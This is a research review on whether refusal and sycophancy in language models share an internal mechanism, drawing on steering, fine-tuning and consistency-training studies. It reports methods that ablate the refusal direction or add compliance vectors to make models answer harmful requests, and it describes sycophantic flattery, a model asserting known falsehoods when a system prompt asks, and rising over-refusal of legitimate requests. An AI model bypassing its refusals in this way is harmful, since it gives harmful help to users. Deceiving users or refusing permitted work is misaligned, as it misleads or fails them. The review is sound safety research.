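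### Suppressing refusal and measuring sycophancy

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured what else changed. They compared five steering methods. DIM ablates a difference-in-means direction at every layer, much as Arditi and colleagues did. ACE (affine concept editing) sets the coordinate along the direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the harmless average was (1, 2), ACE turns (3, 4) into (1, 4) instead of (0, 4). The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector.

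Only DIM and ACE suppressed refusal well. The table shows the share of harmful validation prompts each model complied with after steering. Without steering, compliance on the benchmark was below 5%.

| Model | DIM | ACE | Best of CAA, PCA and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Excluded | 54.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 64.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.7% | 60.8% | 3.6% |

Siu and colleagues rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, and every DIM candidate for Gemma failed this check. Some of the weaker methods did better without this check, with PCA reaching 52.4% in Llama and LAT reaching 57.8%.

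The sycophancy test has 110 prompts from DarkBench, a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was even slightly dishonest in a way that reinforced the user's existing views. For example, a reply might encourage climate scepticism in a user who mentions reading sceptical articles in a conservative newspaper. This behaviour is closest to opinion matching. Siu and colleagues group it with three other social behaviours: favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation.

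They call the size of the side effects entanglement:

E = √[(1/n) Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)²],

where y_d and y′_d are the scores on test d before and after steering, and n is the number of tests outside the steered category. Suppose the four social scores fall by 20, 10, 10 and 5 points. Then E is √(625/4), or 12.5. If one score falls by 25 points and the others don't change, E is also 12.5.

The table gives E in percentage points for several groups of tests, with the harmful share of the squared changes in brackets.

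| Tests | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination steered | Bias steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Suppressing refusal affected social behaviours more than any others, almost entirely for the worse. Siu and colleagues report that sycophancy was among the behaviours that worsened. Version (b) predicts this change, while version (a) predicts the opposite.

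The size of the effect is less clear. An overall E of 12.9 across four social tests is compatible with a typical change in sycophancy of up to 25.8 points. Siu and colleagues also report that social behaviours fell by up to 76%, but this figure is the largest fall in any of those behaviours and is not specific to sycophancy.

### Why sycophancy might increase

Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. They record which changes accompany each intervention but don't claim to show why. They suggest superposition as a possible explanation. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for those features can't all be perpendicular.

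Suppose a feature that encourages sycophancy has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, and an activation has a refusal coordinate of 5. Ablating the refusal direction changes the coordinate along the sycophancy feature by −5 × (−0.2) = +1. The model becomes more sycophantic even if the two behaviours do not otherwise interact. Another hypothesis, from an earlier version of the benchmark, is that the side effects come from shared mechanisms for interpreting prompts. If so, they would be much better evidence for a common mechanism than if they came from accidental overlap.

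Accidental overlap alone should improve some social behaviours and worsen others. The 99% share of harmful effects suggests something more systematic, although a model that already behaves well has more room to get worse. Steering against hallucination and bias is a rough control because it used the same five methods. Its effects on social behaviour were smaller and more mixed, but it was also much less effective at changing the behaviours it targeted, so the interventions were not equally strong.

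The sycophancy test may also partly measure refusal. If a user hints at a contentious opinion, a model that declines to take sides will probably not count as sycophantic. Ablating the refusal direction could make the model decline less often without making it more inclined to please. Questions with a clear factual answer would be a better test, because the model could correct the user without refusing.

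The results for epistemic integrity were mostly improvements, but they are similarly ambiguous. This group includes TruthfulQA and a test of whether a model changes the meaning of an opinion when asked to rephrase it. Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction slightly lowered TruthfulQA scores, so the improvement probably came from the rephrasing test. A model can accommodate a user by faithfully rephrasing an opinion without being sycophantic.

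The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some uncertainty. Its agreement with human judges on DarkBench averages a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues advise treating the DarkBench results as trends rather than precise measurements.

They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those for the target category. This reduced the side effects and usually kept most of the intended effect. The method may be useful in practice, but the smaller side effects aren't evidence that refusal and sycophancy are separate, because the steering is mostly off when the model answers the sycophancy prompts.

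Siu and colleagues did not test whether strengthening refusal reduces sycophancy, because adding the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse everything. They also did not steer sycophancy in their benchmark.

### Steering toward compliance

Zhong and Li steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward a compliant persona. Their steering vector was the difference in means between prompts that told the model to give full, factual answers and prompts that told it to be evasive, withhold information or refuse. They added this vector at layer 20 and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

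They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I can't". If it didn't, they counted it as a bypass when either of two classifiers flagged it as harmful. They called the remaining replies degenerate.

| Intervention | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
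| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Same, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
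| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

The persona vector almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but harmful replies rose only to 42.2%. Another 56.2% were degenerate replies, which Zhong and Li describe as typically incoherent or off-topic, though they did not measure their coherence. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies were classed as degenerate, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to have been incoherent that often. Some of the degenerate replies may be refusals without a stock phrase, or general information that neither classifier labelled harmful. On 50 harmless questions, every reply from the steered models was coherent.

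### Whether the persona blocks refusal

Zhong and Li conclude that compliance and refusal are separate mechanisms, and that the persona stops refusal from being expressed in the later layers.

The geometry supports part of this argument. At layer 20, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions is −0.28 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama, and it reaches −0.34 in Qwen's last layer. The directions therefore oppose each other slightly, but they are far from being opposite ends of one axis.

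Direct cancellation also seems too small to explain the effect. Zhong and Li added the persona vector at a strength of 3 and the refusal direction at a strength of 2, each in units of a reference vector's length at that layer. The cosine between the two is −0.18, so the persona vector lowers the refusal coordinate by only 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 units. Adding 2 units back at layer 22 should more than compensate, yet Llama's refusal rate recovered only to 42.8%. The comparison is rough because the reference length varies between layers.

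The partial recovery looks like real refusal rather than indiscriminate use of stock phrases, because neither steered model refused any of the 50 harmless questions when the refusal direction was added at the late layers.

The failure to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at layer 14 is weaker evidence. The resulting replies count as bypasses 95.8% of the time in Llama, but GPT-4o found almost no harmful information in them, scoring them 0.01 on average on a scale from 0 to 3. Removing the persona at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9% by itself, but only to 31.9% when combined with the layer 14 addition, which may simply have disrupted the model. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the addition may cause a separate failure, and base their main claim on removing the persona.

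That claim has its own difficulty, because removing the persona direction at layer 20 almost undoes the intervention. If v is the unit persona direction, adding any amount α of it and then ablating it gives

(h + αv) − [(h + αv) · v] v = h − (h · v) v.

The α term cancels out, so the result is the same as ablating the persona direction from the original activation. The 96.8% refusal rate therefore mainly shows that Llama still refuses normally without its usual persona component at that layer. Removing a random direction leaves nearly all of the added vector in place, so we would expect no effect. Removing the persona at layer 18 also failed to restore refusal, which is unsurprising because the vector is only added at layer 20.

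At layer 22, two layers after the addition, most of the effect still depended on the persona direction. At layer 24, removing that direction restored only about half of the refusals, so much of the effect had probably spread to other parts of the activation by then.

The experiment's design also partly determines the conclusion that refusal is blocked late. A vector added at layer 20 can't change what earlier layers compute from the prompt, so any effect on the first word of the reply must happen later. A persona that arises without steering could act at any layer. Researchers could test this by instructing the model to adopt a compliant persona instead of steering it, then removing the persona direction and checking whether refusal returns.

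### Compliance is not sycophancy

The persona vector comes from instructions to be direct, complete and accurate. None of these instructions involves praising users or agreeing with their mistakes. A model could explain how a lock works, tell the user that their own theory about locks is wrong, and still follow all of them.

The contrasting instructions also explicitly tell the model to refuse, so it is not very surprising that moving away from them reduces refusal, even though the cosine with the usual refusal direction is small. Zhong and Li did not measure sycophancy. Their experiments are evidence about how compliance relates to refusal, which is only part of version (b).

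### The assistant axis

Zhong and Li also compared both directions with the assistant axis, which Christina Lu and colleagues introduced in 2026. The axis is the difference between a model's mean activations when it responds as its usual assistant and when it plays other roles. It is relevant to version (a), in which learning an assistant's manner produces both refusal and sycophancy.

At layer 20, the compliant persona had a cosine with the assistant axis of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The refusal direction had cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. The main direction of variation across 88 personality traits had a cosine of about 0.52 with the same axis. These results suggest that refusal is not simply a matter of being more like an assistant, since its direction should then have a clearly positive cosine with the axis.

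However, the low cosine is only weak evidence against version (a). The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The model responds as an assistant to both, so whatever the assistant persona contributes equally to each cancels out. Refusal could therefore depend heavily on the persona even though the refusal direction contains little of it. Steering along the assistant axis and measuring both refusal and sycophancy would test this more directly.

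### When vectors share the word "Yes"

Research on how a model's view of the user affects refusal is another reason to be cautious about cosines. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., 2024) tested Llama 2 13B chat on harmful requests rewritten to sound less suspicious. The model answered 39% of them. Subtracting a vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to about 42%. The model also interpreted some dangerous requests more charitably when steered toward certain user traits. A model's view of the user can therefore affect how it understands a request, as well as whether it refuses.

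Ghandeharioun and colleagues made each trait vector from questions with opposite answers, such as "Yes" for a curious user and "No" for one who isn't. They randomised which answer was labelled A, but not which answer indicated the trait. Adding a vector for a good trait should have had much the same effect as subtracting one for a bad trait, but the effects differed. The main difference between the two was which answer, "Yes" or "No", led to more compliance.

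They also report that the geometry of a persona vector predicts its effect on refusal. They made the refusal vector from yes-or-no questions, as they did the trait vectors, so some of the similarity may come from the answer word. For example, suppose the first coordinate represents "Yes" versus "No" and the other two represent separate traits. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 9/10, although the traits are perpendicular. If "No" indicates the first trait instead, its vector becomes (−3, 1, 0) and the cosine changes to −9/10.

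A sycophancy vector made from answers such as "Yes, you're right" and "No, that's wrong" could contain a general tendency to say yes. The usual refusal direction avoids this problem because it comes from requests, not yes-or-no answers. Researchers could check the sycophancy vector for this tendency by including questions where the sycophantic answer is "No", such as when a user asks whether they have made a mistake.

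### Steering sycophancy and measuring refusal

No one appears to have published a test that steers sycophancy and reports both the effect on refusal and the cosine between the two directions. The closest evidence comes from second-hand summaries. Promptfoo's *Steering Vector Safety Gap* lists sycophancy among several behaviours whose steering vectors often have a negative cosine with the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 7B. If this is right, adding a sycophancy vector should tend to reduce refusal, as version (b) predicts.

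OpenTrain, a site that indexes AI research, summarises what appears to be the same study. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The study attributes these changes to overlap with the refusal direction. Both figures are maximums across the steered behaviours, and neither summary gives a cosine or a refusal rate for sycophancy, so the figures are a good reason to run the test but little evidence about its result.

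Even if steering sycophancy clearly reduces refusal, the effect might not be specific to sycophancy. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors that made models answer more harmless requests also made attacks more successful, on average across Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. Vectors that improved data extraction in JSON, a task unrelated to pleasing the user, also made attacks more successful. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) tested 100 harmful requests and likewise found that activation steering can compromise refusal in the Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon-3 families.

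A convincing test would add and subtract the same sycophancy vector and compare the effects on refusal with those of random vectors of equal length. If the two behaviours lay on one axis, refusal should fall when researchers add the vector and rise when they subtract it. General disruption to the model would tend to weaken refusal in both cases. The test would need requests that the model refuses about half the time, since a model that already refuses 97% of requests has little room to refuse more.

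### Two controls that interact

Version (a) fits the steering results worst, because suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic. Version (b) correctly predicts the direction of this effect, and the persona experiments and the reported negative cosines are consistent with it. But a single axis would require a cosine near −1, and even a persona defined partly by not refusing had a cosine far from −1.

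The evidence best fits two separate controls that influence each other, a modified form of version (c), which treats them as independent. The evidence that refusal influences sycophancy comes from one benchmark with small models and a test that may partly measure caution. In the other direction, there is good evidence that steering can weaken refusal, but little yet that a model's tendency to please the user causes this.

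## What happens to refusal when training changes sycophancy

Fine-tuning can change how sycophantic a model is before the test, so researchers can measure refusal without adding a steering vector that might disturb the model. The most direct experiment of this kind is *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang et al., September 2026), which varied how much sycophancy three Qwen3.5 base models (2, 9 and 35 billion parameters) learned, then tested them on harmful requests.

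### Choosing a sycophancy feature

For each model, Wang and colleagues collected 1,400 requests in which pleasing the user conflicts with good judgement, and had the model write both a sycophantic and an independent answer to each. The requests covered seven kinds of conflict, including bad plans, false premises, biased judgements and harmful requests.

An SAE then split the activations for each answer into features. A feature's score for an answer was the average of its five strongest activations over the first 128 tokens. For each feature, Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for the independent answer from the score for the sycophantic one and averaged the differences over all pairs. If a feature scored 6 and 2 on one pair and 3 and 1 on another, its average difference would be 3. They used the feature with the largest average difference.

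Steering confirmed that the feature affects behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it made 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent. But a seventh of the pairs came from harmful requests, so the feature may partly represent complying instead of refusing. If so, the experiment should be more likely to find a link between sycophancy and refusal.

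### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and their colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which developers add the persona vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that shows the trait, then remove the vector once training ends. Wang and colleagues did the same with their SAE feature instead of a persona vector.

Adding a sycophancy feature during training leaves the model less sycophantic because fine-tuning changes the weights only as much as needed to fit the training answers. If the feature already makes a sycophantic answer likely, fine-tuning changes the weights less, and the model is less sycophantic once the feature is removed.

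Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. Let a be the weights' own contribution to sycophancy, a₀ its value before training, a† the total that best fits the training answers, and β the strength of the added feature. Training minimises

J(a) = (w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²,

where w is the importance of fitting the answers and ρ the resistance to change. The minimum is at

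a = [w(a† − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ).

Suppose a₀ = 0, a† = 6, w = 2 and ρ = 1. Ordinary fine-tuning, with β = 0, gives a = 4. Adding the feature during training with β = 3 gives a = 2, and subtracting it with β = −3 gives a = 6. Adding the feature during training therefore lowers a, which is the opposite of its effect in ordinary steering.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on several traits, mainly an "evil" persona that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from malicious answers. In this real training, the vector made those answers easier to predict, as it should if it simply did part of the learning, but only at low strengths. Stronger vectors made the answers harder to predict but protected the model better, lowering its evil score after training from 63.3 out of 100 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9.

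Grant and colleagues found that a strong steering vector pushes the model further toward the trait than the training answers require, so training pushes the model back away from it. This explains only part of preventative steering's protection, because when they removed the part of the training signal along the trait direction, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 reached without preventative steering.

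Two of their other results affect how to read the refusal experiments. Strong preventative steering can also block harmless learning. When the malicious answers were all in capitals, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 50.8% after preventative steering at strength 2. Vectors can also affect traits other than their own. The evil vector reduced how much sycophancy the model learned, but the sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that the added vector represents sycophancy specifically.

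### Refusal of plain requests

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. They trained one version normally and others with the feature added or subtracted, then removed the feature for all tests. They measured sycophancy as the share of 400 replies that contained excessive flattery or validation, and direct refusal as the share of 296 plainly worded harmful requests that the model refused.

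In the 35B model, adding the feature reduced sycophantic replies from 345 of 400 under ordinary fine-tuning to 131, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. Refusal rose by only 1.7 points, or five more refusals, which could be chance. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1. In the 9B model, sycophancy fell by a large amount and refusal fell slightly.

Subtracting the feature made all three models considerably more sycophantic, but refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model.

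Wang and colleagues also repeated the training with three random SAE features. At matched low strengths, the chosen feature controlled sycophancy better than any random one. But random features could increase direct refusal at least as much as the chosen feature, so even the small increase in refusal in the 35B model may be unrelated to sycophancy.

The sycophancy test partly overlaps with refusal, because 57 of its 400 prompts were harmful requests. Those prompts can account for at most 57 of the 214 sycophantic replies that disappeared in the 35B model, so most of the change came from prompts that were not harmful requests.

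These results are good evidence against a single axis of accommodation, since large changes in sycophancy in both directions had no consistent effect on refusal. They cover flattery and validation better than false agreement. The experiment also started from base models, so the refusal it measured was largely learned in pretraining. The 9B base model already refused 87.2% of the plain requests. Refusal learned in post-training might respond differently.

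### Refusal under pressure

To measure pressure refusal, Wang and colleagues added to each request a short text that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. They used feature settings of 10 in the 2B model, 80 in the 9B model and 30 in the 35B model, which were stronger than in most of the direct tests.

| Model | Training | Plain requests refused | Requests refused under pressure |
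|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None (base model) | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | Fine-tuning with feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None (base model) | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | Fine-tuning with feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None (base model) | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| | Fine-tuning with feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

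Ordinary fine-tuning on the sycophantic mixture lowered pressure refusal by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. Adding the feature during training regained 17.6 points in the 2B model, 14.5 in the 9B model and 26.4 in the 35B model, or about 95% of the 35B model's loss.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two fine-tuned versions on only the requests that both refused when plainly worded. In the 35B model, pressure made the ordinary version, but not the version trained with the feature, give harmful help on 54 of these requests, and the reverse never happened. The counts were 29 and 2 in the 9B model, and 16 and 1 in the 2B model. Differences this large are very unlikely to come from the choice of test requests.

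In the two larger models, the benefit appeared mainly under pressure. Version (b) predicts this if eagerness to please matters only when the user makes it relevant. The 2B model doesn't fit, because adding the feature raised refusal of plain requests by 33.8 points, almost twice as much as it raised refusal under pressure.

### Other explanations for the pressure results

Each added text combines social pressure with a request for a direct answer, and two include an explicit instruction not to refuse. Half of the training examples taught the model to follow instructions, so it could comply because it has become better at following them, without being any more sycophantic.

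The base models also refused more often with the added text than without it, by more than 23 points in the 2B model. Text that asks an assistant not to refuse may signal that assistants normally refuse the request, and a base model may therefore continue with a refusal. Fine-tuning could have weakened that association as well as any resistance to pressure.

Ordinary fine-tuning alone can also weaken refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass through Alpaca, a harmless dataset. The share of harmful requests whose responses received the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar effect. Protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning can prevent much of the loss of refusal caused by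 harmful examples, but Wang and colleagues did not protect them.

Without a reported run on Alpaca alone, we can't tell how much of the lost refusal came from the sycophantic answers. Refusal of plain requests fell by less than 9 points in every model, which suggests that a general loss of refusal is not the whole explanation. But better instruction-following could produce the same pattern, because only the pressured requests include an instruction to comply.

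The feature's role is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report no random-feature runs under pressure. At high strengths, random features reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the chosen feature did. Grant and colleagues also found that strong preventative steering can block unrelated learning, so a strong vector might preserve refusal by making the model learn less from the fine-tuning data. The runs with the feature subtracted stayed close to ordinary fine-tuning, but they used strengths of only 0.5 to 3, so they are a poor control for a large disturbance.

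In the 2B model, adding the feature reduced sycophancy at both strength 5 and strength 10, but direct refusal fell by 7.1 points at strength 5 and rose by 33.8 points at strength 10. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between the two behaviours.

Wang and colleagues describe the revised training settings behind the pressure results as exploratory, and they trained with one random seed. The 54-to-0 result is too lopsided to dismiss as an artefact of choosing the best run, but other seeds could give a larger or smaller effect.

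A stronger test would compare three fine-tuning runs from the same model: one on sycophantic answers, one on independent answers to the same requests, and one on neutral instructions alone. It would also test praise or disappointment separately from the order to comply. If sycophancy causes the loss of refusal, the model trained on sycophantic answers should lose the most refusal under praise alone, and adding the feature should restore more refusal than adding equally strong random features.

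### Preventative steering in chat models

A similar experiment found no consistent benefit for refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the fine-tuned models scored at least 89 out of 100 for sycophancy. The table gives each model's sycophancy score at strength 3 and the change in harmful compliance between strengths 0 and 3.

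| Model | Sycophancy score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance on HarmBench | Harmful compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20% to 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48% to 48% | 42% to 59% |

Sycophancy fell most in Llama, where harmful compliance rose slightly on one test and fell slightly on the other. On a third test, StrongREJECT, harmful compliance fell in both Qwen models, from 17% to 5% in the 7B model and from 67% to 61% in the 14B model. These are single runs without confidence intervals, so the small changes could be noise. But the results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that reducing sycophancy does not reliably increase refusal, this time in models with refusal training.

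The same method had a much larger effect on refusal when Tang and colleagues applied it to hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced harmful compliance on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score only fell to 77.3. Without steering, harmful compliance was 72% after fine-tuning on hallucinated answers and 20% after fine-tuning on sycophantic ones, so training on hallucinated answers appears to damage refusal far more. Preventative steering seems to undo much of that damage. An intervention can therefore restore refusal without removing much of the trait it targets, so a gain in refusal alone would be weak evidence for a link with sycophancy.

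Both studies first trained the models to be sycophantic. It would be simpler to reduce the sycophancy that a chat model already has. Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical answers that did not encourage sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector during this training reduced the model's sycophancy to about zero and barely changed its general knowledge, but they did not measure refusal. Pandey's DPO training, which reduced sycophancy while leaving the signal for users' errors almost intact, would be another good starting point.

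### One method for sycophancy and jailbreaks

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures to ignore irrelevant text. A model may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, or refuse a request until someone puts it inside a role-play. They trained each model to respond to the altered prompt as it had responded to the original.

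One version of the method trains on the model's own answer to the original prompt. The other trains the activations on the altered prompt to match those on the original. The two worked about equally well against sycophancy, but training on answers worked much better against jailbreaks. It lowered the average attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 5.7%, compared with 38.1% for training on activations.

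That difference is weak evidence that the two problems have different internal causes. Irpan and colleagues matched activations only over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Some jailbreaks add text at the end, which leaves little to match, and this limitation of the method may explain why it is worse at stopping jailbreaks.

One kind of training can change two behaviours through separate components, so the method's success on both jailbreaks and sycophancy is not evidence that they share a mechanism. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for the two problems, and their main results don't cover how training on one affects the other. A useful next step would be to test the sycophancy-trained models on jailbreaks and the jailbreak-trained models on sycophancy. If only the behaviour targeted in training improved, that would suggest separate mechanisms.

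### Training models to reject illogical requests

Refusal training might also reduce sycophancy. The nearest evidence comes from *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025), which asked models to write persuasive letters that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, a letter might warn that a brand-name drug has new side effects and tell patients to take the generic version instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could match the names correctly, but each complied with all 50 requests.

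Prompts changed this behaviour considerably. When the prompt allowed the model to reject the request and instructed it to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of 50 requests and gave the correct reason. This suggests their compliance is shallow, at least in the sense that a short instruction was enough to make them use knowledge they already had. Llama-3-8B rejected 66% of requests without explaining the error, so the prompt could get it to refuse without it showing that it understood why.

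Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 examples in which a model rejects such a request. On cancer drugs absent from the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of its replies, and Llama did in 70%. Both models also rejected more requests based on false distinctions outside medicine, such as one between a writer and that writer's pseudonym.

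Some of this improvement may come from a general tendency to reject requests. After training, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 reasonable requests and Llama with 12, and both rejected more than before. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and might not reveal unnecessary refusals.

The study shows that a model trained to reject one kind of false premise can also learn to reject others. It doesn't establish a link between safety refusals and sycophancy, because the training examples taught the models both to refuse and to resist a false premise. Chen and colleagues do not report how the training affected responses to harmful requests, flattery or opinion matching. A direct test would be to train a model only on refusals of harmful requests that contain no factual error, then measure whether it corrects mistaken users more often. The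 test should also include users who are right, because a model that objected to everything would otherwise appear less sycophantic.

### Comparing versions of commercial models

Developers sometimes cover both behaviours in system cards, their reports on testing new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it also refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it refused more legitimate ones.

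Both changes fit version (b), but this comparison can't show that one caused the other. Developers try to improve both behaviours in each release and may change much of the training data at once, so both could improve even if their mechanisms were entirely separate. Unnecessary refusals also increased, so some of the gain may come from greater caution.

Comparing many versions would not remove this problem, because steady progress on both behaviours would produce a correlation even without a shared mechanism. Researchers could learn more if developers released results for pairs of checkpoints that differ only in their sycophancy data or only in their refusal data.

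Versions in which one behaviour improves and the other gets worse are more informative, because they show that the two need not change together. But the tests still have to distinguish deference to users from deference to developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to assert claims it knows to be false when a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) asks it to. Following such instructions too readily is a failure of honesty, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more sycophantic toward users.
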